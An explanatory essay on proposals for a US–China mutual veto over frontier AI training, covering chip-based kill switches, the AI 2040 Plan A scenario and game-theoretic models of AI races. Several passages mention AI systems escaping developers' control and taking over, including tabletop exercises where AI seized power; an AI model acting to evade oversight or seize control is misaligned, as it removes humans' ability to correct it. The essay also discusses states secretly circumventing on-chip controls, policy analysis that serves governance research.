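# Why the leading AI power rejects a mutual veto over frontier training

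## What is a mutual veto over frontier AI training?

A mutual veto over frontier AI training is an arrangement that lets each of two states stop specified AI training by the other. Training is the long computation that turns a blank model into a capable one, and frontier training is the training of models at least as capable as the best existing ones. The two states are the United States, which leads in frontier AI, and China, which is second. Researchers have recently proposed such a veto, but no government appears to have formally done so.

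Proposals for a mutual veto respond to worries about power as well as safety. *Part III* of a report series on security hardware for AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a state with an early lead uses its AI to build better AI faster, until other states have no practical way to catch up. The resulting technology might eventually undermine even their nuclear deterrents. A state that foresaw this would have a reason to strike early, and the leader would have a reason to rush. Other researchers worry more about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and the developers cannot stop them. A veto would let each government halt the other's most advanced work before either outcome occurred.

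### Why chips make a veto conceivable

Once researchers find a better way to train a model, the idea can spread to anyone who hears of it, and nobody can take it back. But frontier training also needs a great deal of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models), which is bulky, expensive and concentrated in a small number of places.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a mid-2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, puts the price of the H100, a well-known AI chip, at about $40,000, so no ordinary laptop or phone contains one. It estimates that training a frontier model on consumer devices instead would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. It also reports that the largest successful training run spread across scattered locations has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even with proper AI chips.

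The supply chain is narrow too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Most of the finished chips go into data centres that can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Washington and Beijing could together trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips by using sellers' customer records and looking for these highly visible buildings. The group favours chip controls, and a real inventory might find fewer. Even so, chips are the most practical thing to count for a government that wants to restrain AI that way.

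The United States has most of the world's AI compute. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, reports the shares that the AI Futures Project assumes just before an imagined deal around the end of this decade: 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. These shares are assumptions rather than measurements, but the ten-to-one ratio between the United States and China fits Forethought's own judgement that China today is well behind in both compute and its ability to improve algorithms.

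The gap looks much smaller when measured in time. The leader's lead is usually defined as the number of months since it reached the follower's present capability. Astral Codex Ten guessed in mid-2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in six to twelve months if trends held. This is an informal extrapolation, and it leaves out anything American companies have built but not announced. Still, it suggests that a country with a tenth of the hardware can stay within about a year of the frontier.

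### Two forms of veto

Aarne and Petrie wrote their report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, about a proposed technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The technology consists of an extra processor, sealed in a secure enclosure with an AI chip, that can certify what the chip has computed and restrict what it computes next. The possible uses they list include seven ways for major states to assure one another that AI will not upset the balance of power. One of these is a mutual veto, which comes in two forms.

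The simpler form is a veto on compute itself. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute through an operating licence, a recurring electronic permission that a chip needs to keep working. A state would exercise the veto by not issuing the next permission, and the other side's chips would stop when the current one expired. The chips would stop for every purpose, so a bank or hospital that relied on them would lose service along with the laboratory training the model that prompted the veto.

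The narrower form is a veto only on novel training runs that push the frontier, or on new, scaled-up deployments of existing models, so ordinary business could continue. Aarne and Petrie describe this version as more targeted but difficult to implement. Someone can switch off a chip without knowing what it is computing, but switching it off only for frontier training requires a rule that separates frontier training from everything else. Elsewhere in the report, they doubt that anyone can yet write a program that tells, from technical information on the chip alone, whether an arbitrary computation is dangerous. This is hard partly because the people writing the rules would be regulating technology that its own developers do not fully understand.

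An agreement could also create a similar power without calling it a veto. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that carry built-in rules, such as a limit on the size of any training run, and that accept new rules only when all participants, or a large fraction of them, have signed the change cryptographically. If the existing rule forbids training above today's scale, either state in a two-party agreement could keep frontier training at that scale by declining to sign a change.

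Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly. Its purpose is to give lagging states some leverage to negotiate for the leading states to slow down or share technology with them. The veto is therefore at least as much a bargaining tool as a safety measure. They concede that most guarantees of this kind are "a big ask".

A mutual veto differs from four related arrangements. A compute cap fixes in advance how much hardware or computation each side may use, and within the cap neither side needs the other's permission. A verified pause, such as the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose, halts capability advances on both sides and lets each check the other's compliance, but gives neither the power to switch off the other's training. A notification duty requires a state to tell its rival about a training run, which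 the rival can object to but cannot prevent. A threat of sabotage lets a state stop its rival's training without the rival's consent, and Aarne and Petrie describe the mutual veto as a less explosive variant of a standoff built on such threats.

### Plan A

The most developed plan that includes a mutual veto is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The group had earlier written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a race to build superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) ends very badly. Plan A is also a year-by-year scenario, but the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

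Under the deal, the two governments start in 2029 by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, locating existing ones, and moving nearly all chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. Training stops for about six months while engineers refit existing data centres so that they can serve customers but cannot carry out large training runs. AI development then resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems roughly match the best human experts, the countries stop again and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe.

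Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, explained the rest of the plan in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would make their research public by publishing their model architectures, training methods and running logs of activity in their research data centres. Customers' conversations would stay private. He argues that a government auditor who visits once a month doesn't see what the laboratory does between visits and may not understand what the staff show them, while rival companies reading the logs as they appear would be much harder to fool. He also thinks public research is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

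The veto is called mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would need steady encrypted "continue" messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. Without these messages, the chips would stop working. According to Astral Codex Ten, this technology might not be ready in time, and the two sides would then use cruder kill switches. As a second safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, each within easy reach of the other country's forces. Kokotajlo is open to other host countries. He reasons that a Chinese missile strike on data centres in Northern Virginia could easily start a world war, whereas seizing some buildings in Mongolia might not. He recommends both safeguards because some politicians will distrust an electronic switch and others will refuse to build abroad.

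The data centres are designed to be destroyed because the deal holds back software while chips keep accumulating. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates to work out the effect. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement run about five times faster. A hundredfold is two tenfold steps, so a burst that began in 2033 would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one before the deal. One that began in 2040 would run about 600 times faster. Something that would once have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. Destroying the compute built since the deal is supposed to put both countries back where they started.

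Plan A would give each government a sweeping veto on paper, since either could shut down all of the other's new compute. But Kokotajlo wants each country to regulate its own companies rather than approve the other's training runs one by one. He gives the example of a Chinese company working on AI that learns continually on the job, which frightens American officials but not the Chinese regulator. Washington could protest or threaten tariffs. It would cut off the "continue" messages only if it feared the research more than losing its own data centres, because China would presumably retaliate in kind. The two governments would therefore bargain over which training runs may proceed, with each able to threaten a shutdown.

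The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains "only half of a deal" because it has no decision procedures. That seems a fair complaint. Kokotajlo describes the two sides working things out by "yelling", but they would need a procedure for settling the matter if one government wanted to raise the shared ceiling and the other did not.

Forethought, which also thinks the plan would leave China stronger relative to the United States, doubts that anyone would use the veto. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but under Plan A it would deter each side from punishing a violation, because the punisher would lose its own data centres too. Kokotajlo agrees that the loss would be huge and says it should be, because otherwise countries would destroy each other's computers over trade disputes. He also grants that a government that thought things would probably turn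 out fine might let a violation pass. The veto would therefore restrain a country only if its rival was badly frightened, and a country could cheat in the hope that its rival wasn't frightened enough to respond.

### The authors' own odds

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to the summary that 80,000 Hours published with the interview. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that it "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for. Kokotajlo had changed his estimate by early August, when he recorded an interview with Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication. He called it very encouraging that about a thousand AI company employees had petitioned for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate internationally on doing so.

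Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan. He thinks the plan would most likely fail because regulators on both sides approved a system that was in fact dangerous, which could happen even if the deal held for years. He ranks a breakdown of the deal second, and mentions a war over Taiwan as one possible cause.

The closest thing to a test of its durability is a set of tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. The group has run about ten that start from Plan A. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, the players restricted compute for a few years but made little progress on safety, and then a new American administration lifted the restrictions and AI systems took over. This is a small sample, and in every game the organisers stipulated at the outset that both governments wanted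 a deal.

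## Why would an equal veto cost the leader more than the follower?

An equal veto does more damage to the state with more training to block. The United States leads, so nearly all the frontier runs subject to the veto in the early years would be American. China could meanwhile keep training smaller models and catch up. It could also ask for concessions in return for approving American runs. How much each state loses depends on what the veto covers, and some designs would hurt the follower more than the leader.

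### What the leader would give up

A lead in AI is usually worth more than the extra sales it brings. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). In an essay on how the competition might look in 2028, the American developer Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it calls "enormously advantageous". Anthropic's assessment is not neutral, because the company would profit from the controls it recommends on Chinese laboratories.

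A lead might also compound. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI-driven boom in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. The American economy would multiply by 2.5 each year and the Chinese one by 2, so the ratio between them would grow by a quarter annually. After ten years that ratio would be about nine times larger, enough for America to crush its rival. If AI really produced growth like that, the leader would lose much more than a year's profits from a year's delay. A veto would do the leader far less harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary industry.

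### How the gap changes

Suppose a single number could measure a country's AI capability, with the leader at 100 and the follower at 70. Without a veto, the leader gains 20 points a year and the follower 25. These numbers are invented, but the follower gains faster because copying is easier than discovering. According to Astral Codex Ten, most advances made in one country quickly reach the other. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close by evading American export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

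| What the veto stops | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 95 | 25 |
| Only runs beyond 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| All large runs | 100 | 70 | 30 |

If the veto stops only runs beyond 100, the leader loses its whole year's progress and the follower loses nothing. The leader has the same right to block, but the follower has no run beyond 100 to propose. The leader's veto can hold the follower back only once the follower reaches 100, after about 14 months, and by then the lead is gone. Without a veto, the follower would have needed six years to catch up.

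If all large runs stop, by contrast, the leader gives up 20 points of progress and the follower gives up 25. The follower then has the stronger reason to object, because it had been closing the gap by 5 points a year and now stays 30 points behind for as long as the stop lasts.

The second result depends on the growth rates. If the follower gained only 15 points a year, the gap would widen from 30 to 35 without a veto. A complete stop would hold the gap at 30, so the leader would forgo a 5-point increase in its lead. A veto on frontier runs alone would still hurt the leader more than a complete stop, since the gap would shrink to 15.

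The asymmetry depends on what the veto covers. A veto on novel frontier runs, the narrower of Aarne and Petrie's two forms, sets the leader back most relative to the follower. A veto on compute affects the two more evenly, because the leader could answer a shutdown with one of its own, although it has far more compute to lose.

### The price of consent

Aarne and Petrie expect states to use a veto mainly as leverage. A second invented example shows roughly what that leverage is worth. The leader wants to carry out a training run worth 100 to it, but neither side gets anything unless the follower consents. If they split the 100 evenly, the follower gets 50, which it might take as money, chips or access to the finished model.

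The leader can also charge for its consent. If the follower's runs are worth 40, the leader charges 20, which reduces its net payment to the follower from 50 to 30. Both sides end with 70, whereas without the veto the leader would have 100 and the follower 40. If the follower's runs are worth 0, perhaps because it is too far behind to attempt anything the veto covers, the leader receives nothing for its consent. It pays the full 50, and each side ends with 50.

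With an even split, the net payment is half the difference between what the two sides' runs are worth, so they always end up equal. An equal veto transfers the most from leader to follower when the race is most one-sided. Two states with equally valuable runs would pay each other the same amount, and neither would lose.

An even split is a reasonable starting assumption when both sides are equally patient and neither has anything to fall back on, but here one side may be more patient. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that must first agree on terms and then keep each other to them. Either can hold out for a better deal. In one version of the model, neither state knows how much delay hurts the other, and the state that is hurt more gives in sooner. Under a veto that covers only frontier runs, the leader's project sits idle during the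 talks while the follower catches up, so the follower could probably hold out for more than half. The leader could push that share back down by threatening tariffs or other penalties, so the outcome would depend on much more than AI.

Fearon also finds that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last. He accepts cooperation theorists' argument that a long future makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish cheating later. But he points out that a long future also makes good terms more valuable, and so worth a longer delay. A veto meant to last ten years would be harder to negotiate than one meant to last six months.

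The follower may also object to the run itself because it expects the run to weaken its position. Suppose it puts that harm at 30 points. The two sides then have only 70 to share. The follower needs 30 to make up for the harm and 35 as its half of the remainder, so the amount the leader must give up for its consent rises to 65. If the follower expected more than 100 points of harm, the leader could not offer enough to change its mind, and the follower would block the run.

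Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which chips stop working unless every major state regularly signs an update to the chips' rules. They warn that this could let a state "extract excessive concessions from others". A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could be especially dangerous, since it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. As one remedy, they suggest letting some fraction of the signatories extend the existing rules. With only two signatories, one signature would have to be enough to prevent either state from holding out. Even then, a leader that wanted to train beyond the old limit would need its rival's consent.

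They conclude that agreements to preserve the balance of power are "very costly" for states that would otherwise get ahead. Such states would much prefer to promise that their AI will not threaten other countries' sovereignty, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, and keep training. Followers have good reason to distrust that offer, because if AI later produced a threatening technology that nobody had thought to ban, they would by then be too weak to bargain over it. They would do better to demand a veto early, while their military and economic power still gives them leverage.

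### When states refuse a deal that benefits both

A leader might accept these losses if the veto made it much safer. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a state would turn down a beneficial deal because its rival would gain even more from it. They call this a dispute over relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, criticized scholars who believed that international institutions could help states cooperate without a world government, and who saw cheating as the main obstacle. Grieco, a realist, argued that they had misunderstood how the lack of a higher authority affects states' willingness to cooperate. Realists hold that a state must also worry about a partner that keeps its word but gains more, because the partner may later use that gain against it.

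Let V be what a state gains from a deal, W what its rival gains, and k how much the state cares about the difference. The state then values the deal at V − k(W − V). Suppose the leader gains 10 from a veto, mostly in safety, and the follower gains 30. The leader values the deal at 10 − 20k, so it accepts if k is below 0.5 but refuses if k is above 0.5, even though it would have gained 10 points.

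The answer then depends on k, and the formula does not explain what determines k. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states' concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face, so theorists needn't build it into states' preferences. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares this to how economists assume that a company wants to maximise profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and explain differences in its behaviour by differences in the market. Similarly, a state might care little about a rival's gain when war is unlikely and a great deal when the gain could help the rival to attack.

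Washington might not mind if China gained more than the United States from a deal on air traffic. It would mind China gaining more from an AI veto if it thought that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the other. Miller adds that the usual remedy for cheating, retaliating in the next round, fails if one side can eliminate the other in the current round.

Snidal's central result, which he defends in the exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), is that concern for relative gains does less to prevent cooperation as the number of states increases. When there are many rivals, a state that gains less than one partner may still gain on the others. A state with only one rival can't offset its relative loss this way. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case, so Snidal's result gives less reason to expect cooperation here than in a trade negotiation among dozens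 of countries.

According to Fearon, relative gains can block a mutually beneficial deal only if two conditions hold: the states cannot credibly promise not to use their gains to extort more later, and they cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power. The first condition probably holds for the United States and China, since neither could bind its future governments not to exploit an AI advantage. Whether the second holds depends on the terms of the deal. In the example above, a veto on runs beyond 100 destroys the leader's position, while a complete stop roughly preserves it. The theory therefore gives a much stronger reason to expect the United States to refuse the veto than to refuse the complete stop.

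However, neither government knows how much any agreement would shift the balance. Fearon notes that states that are very averse to risk and unsure about future relative gains might prefer no deal to any division. This could apply to AI, where forecasts of capability a few years ahead have often been badly wrong.

The leader might avoid this problem by conceding a little at a time and receiving something for each concession. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly bargain over territory, where holding more territory improves a state's chances in a war. They always settle without fighting, provided that giving up slightly more territory makes a state only slightly less likely to win. If AI capability works the same way, the leader could safely trade away part of its lead. But if a small gain in capability could set off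 rapid self-improvement, a single small concession might be decisive, and the model would no longer guarantee a settlement.

### Would a deal strengthen China?

American sceptics of arms control have long objected to equal rules. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to escape its obligations. Its partners enforce the agreements through their own legal systems, so a rule that looks equal binds only one side. Dodge and Hochberg expect efforts to tame the rivalry to hurt the United States disproportionately. Their objection applies more to a written promise than to a veto built into chips, which would not need a Chinese court to enforce it. It would still matter if China could hide chips or tamper with them more easily than the United States could.

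Forethought worries more specifically that Plan A would bring China level with the United States in algorithms, because companies would have to publish their research, and nearly level in compute. In the plan's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute, China has 20 per cent and everyone else has 45 per cent. Each side also keeps some older chips in storage, where the other cannot veto their use. These are still divided as all chips were before the deal, with 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else.

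These shares illustrate relative gains. Total compute would grow about ten-thousandfold by 2040, so the American stock would become roughly 4,400 times as large as before the deal, and the Chinese stock 25,000 times as large. The American advantage over China would still fall from ten to one to less than two to one. The American share would fall by 45 percentage points, of which 12 would go to China and the rest to other countries.

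If the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be in a much better position to win the resulting race. If both sides destroyed them, only the stored chips would remain and the American advantage would return to ten to one, but China would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought thinks China could well end up dominant in these scenarios because of its industrial strength, and the likely result would be a single global dictator.

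Forethought nevertheless calls the objection "far from decisive" because it judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance. Forethought does not put numbers on either risk, so a reader who worries more about Chinese dominance than about an AI takeover could accept its whole analysis and still find the objection decisive.

The objection also applies mostly to other parts of Plan A, the published research and shared growth in compute that bring China level with the United States. The veto would restore most of the American lead in compute if either side used it, so China's threat to use it is less believable than the American one. If the United States broke the deal, China could respond by shutting everything down, but it would then face a rival with ten times its compute instead of less than twice as much. The United States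 would improve its relative position by using the veto. A mutual veto can therefore favour the original leader, at least once the follower has caught up in chips that the veto would destroy.

### What the follower pays

The follower has its own reasons to dislike a veto. An agreement that stops both sides where they stand keeps it in second place. In the first example, a complete stop would prevent the follower from overtaking the leader after six years. The follower would also lose the use of any better models it would have trained in the meantime, some of which might have had nothing to do with the rivalry.

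The 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border is a precedent for treating this as a real loss. It reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after 1962. Miller counts it as a relative loss for India, which accepted less than it wanted while China kept what it had. The goodwill that followed did not change who held the land. A Chinese official might likewise see a treaty that confirmed American leadership in AI as a loss for China.

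Chinese policy gives some support to that guess. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes the Chinese government as supporting international work on AI safety but also strongly committed to sovereignty, development rights and building its own technology. A freeze at the present level would conflict with at least its commitments to development rights and to building its own technology.

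The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A partly because the plan offers it something better than a freeze. Astral Codex Ten explains that China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". The shared ceiling gives the follower time to catch up, whereas the leader would prefer a freeze that kept its advantage. China's willingness to accept a freeze would depend on what it expected to happen without one. It would lose a lot by freezing if it was about to overtake the United States, but if it expected the gap to widen, second place might look like the best position it could keep.

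## When is it rational for the leader to refuse?

A comparison of each side's capability losses leaves out the possibility that the race ends in disaster for both. A leader that expects to win might still prefer an agreement if winning carried a serious risk of losing control of the AI. Several recent models are meant to identify the point at which a rational leader would switch from refusing an agreement to preferring one.

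### The odds of winning and the odds of disaster

Aarne and Petrie set out the simplest of these models in an appendix. Two states can either follow shared rules for safe AI development or race each other. Cooperation is worth 1 to each, because it preserves the present balance of power and avoids the major risks. Winning the race is worth U(W), so a value of 2 would mean that a state wanted dominance twice as much as the present balance. Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe such as loss of control or a great-power war. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in such a catastrophe for both sides. P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins if it is the first to break the agreement.

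A state prefers the agreement when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

The left side is the state's expected value from racing, which is the value of winning multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of coming first. Under the heading "Entering the treaty", Aarne and Petrie apply the same condition to states that have not yet signed. The only change is that one state starts ahead and so has a better chance of winning.

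Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of it. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, more than the 1 the leader gets from signing, so it refuses. At 20 per cent, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it signs. The leader switches at a risk of about 16.7 per cent. For a follower with a 20 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth only 0.27 at the lower risk and 0.24 at the higher one, so it signs in both cases.

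The table applies the same condition to other values. Each entry is the risk of catastrophe above which the leader signs.

| Leader's chance of winning | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 | Winning worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | signs at any risk | 17% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% | 58% |
| 95% | 30% | 47% | 65% |

Aarne and Petrie conclude that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning may gain by joining, given plausible values. This is true, but their own figures support it only within narrow limits. They assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk is at least 10 per cent. At exactly those values, a state signs only if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent, so a leader with an 80 per cent chance would refuse. It would sign if the risk were somewhat higher, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39.

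They also write that once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning. But the threshold should be 1 − 1/U(W) by their own inequality. If winning is worth 1.5, even a leader certain to win would sign once P(doom) passed one third, not two thirds.

The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount it held would put the value of winning between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. Their result is very sensitive to this choice. A leader that valued winning at 2 would keep refusing until the risk reached 38 per cent.

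The model makes the admittedly unrealistic assumption that defeat is no better than catastrophe, when most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse to sign until the risk of catastrophe reached about 22 per cent. The follower would still sign at any risk. The model also assumes a very equal agreement, but the follower could offer concessions to make signing worth more than 1 to the leader.

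After signing, each state has to consider whether the other will cheat. If inspectors catch violations quickly, the first state to cheat gains little, and its chance of winning stays near 50 per cent. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on inspection could be more stable than one that builds the rules into chips, because a state with a secret way around those rules would have longer to build a lead. A veto enforced through chips would have the same weakness.

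### When the leader would pause and the follower would not

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the follower always wants the agreement at least as much as the leader does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence that each state can join or ignore, and finds conditions in which the leader would stop and the follower would not. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

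The model has four variables. The capability gap is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming second is no disadvantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning safely, so a C of 4 means the harm is four times as large as the benefit. Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and the more of it there is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

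Each state either pauses or races. If the winner paused, its AI is safe. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone. Racing improves a state's odds of winning whatever its rival does, but if both race, the odds are the same as if both had paused.

Four outcomes are possible. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race, even if they expect it to end badly, because each fears the other's victory more. In Trust, each would pause if it could count on the other to pause too, but would otherwise race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

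The next table uses Roussel and colleagues' formulas to show which values of C produce each outcome, assuming that the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. The odds in the left column apply when both states make the same choice.

| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
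| 70% | below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | never | above 4.9 |
| 80% | below 2.9 | never | 2.9 to 3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

In the last row, the leader does better by pausing and the follower by racing, the reverse of the simple story in which the leader refuses and the follower agrees. With C at 1, losing control is as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader's chance of winning falls from 95 to 81 per cent, but its own AI will be safe. Pausing is worth 0.78 to the leader and racing 0.66. The follower gambles because it expects to lose anyway. Its chance of winning is 5 per cent if both pause and 19 per cent if it races alone. Even allowing for the risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.13 to the follower and pausing 0.05.

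A leader in this position would want the power to make the follower pause too, because that would raise its own expected value from 0.78 to 0.95. The follower's would fall from 0.13 to 0.05, so the follower would be the one to refuse.

But subversion requires a very dominant leader. When the leader's odds of winning are 80 per cent, it almost disappears, and both states race for most values of C below 3. Nobody knows whether the present American lead gives it odds of 80 per cent or 95 per cent, and the model's recommendations differ greatly between the two. A smaller winner's advantage would make the follower more willing to pause. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the benefit of a safe win, a follower facing a leader with 95 per cent odds would pause once C passed 2.4 instead of 3.9.

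The leader's willingness to stop in this model also depends on the generous assumption that a pause by both sides would leave its chance of eventually winning unchanged and make its victory safe. In Aarne and Petrie's account, the leader has to give up its chance of victory in exchange for the present balance of power. An American official who expected China to catch up during a pause would find Aarne and Petrie's account much closer to the real choice.

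It isn't settled which side should stop first. The LessWrong post *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that under certain conditions the best move is for the follower to drop out and credibly signal that it has done so. Roussel and colleagues don't claim that the conditions for a moratorium already exist. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary of their work by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls that "a separate question".

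### Letting the follower catch up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the leader does lose its lead by slowing down. The model has two profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to increase its capability, from zero to a fixed maximum speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises steadily at less than the maximum speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

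The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. If the danger is low, two evenly matched firms cannot sustain a slowdown, because either would do better by racing. If it is high, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

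Even when restraint is stable, unequal rivals behave differently. The follower races until it catches up. If safety is far behind, the leader races too, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety. If safety is closer, the leader stops or slows down and gives up its whole lead by letting the follower catch up. Both then advance only as fast as safety does. Sometimes the leader does best to race a little further before it stops.

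Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold with a small lead. If the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing after drawing level, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. It would get 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it refuses to slow down. If the follower also slows down after drawing level, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. By slowing down, the leader therefore risks losing about 0.005 for a chance to gain about 0.025, which is worthwhile if it thinks there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that the follower will slow down too.

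These profits are invented, and a government that feared permanent domination would see much more to lose. Still, the example suggests one reason for a leader to want a mutual veto. If the follower caught up, the leader could block its frontier runs instead of relying on its goodwill.

The leader also has to see what the follower is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. When the danger is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops,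 but poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

### Would a worse disaster make states more careful?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that accelerating can be rational for equal rivals. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost. Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of 20, before the shared cost. If that cost is below 20, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 20, both could stay at the normal pace, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out unequal payoffs.

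Root (2026) reaches a similar result from a harsher starting point in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's first game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, though both would grow faster by cooperating. Adding the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear will not stop a race already under way. Suppose that deploying a powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 = −120 to a state. Letting the rival deploy is worth −200, because the state faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. The state therefore deploys first, although both sides would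 be better off if neither did. A worse disaster would not change this choice, because the risk is the same whichever side deploys. If each side lost 10,000, the two values would be −1,920 and −2,000, and deploying first would still be better by 80.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival has only a 70 per cent chance of deploying safely, and a disaster is valued at −1,000, letting the rival go first is worth −300. Going first is then better by 180 instead of 80. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. An American government that thought Chinese AI was less safe might therefore race harder the more it feared a disaster.

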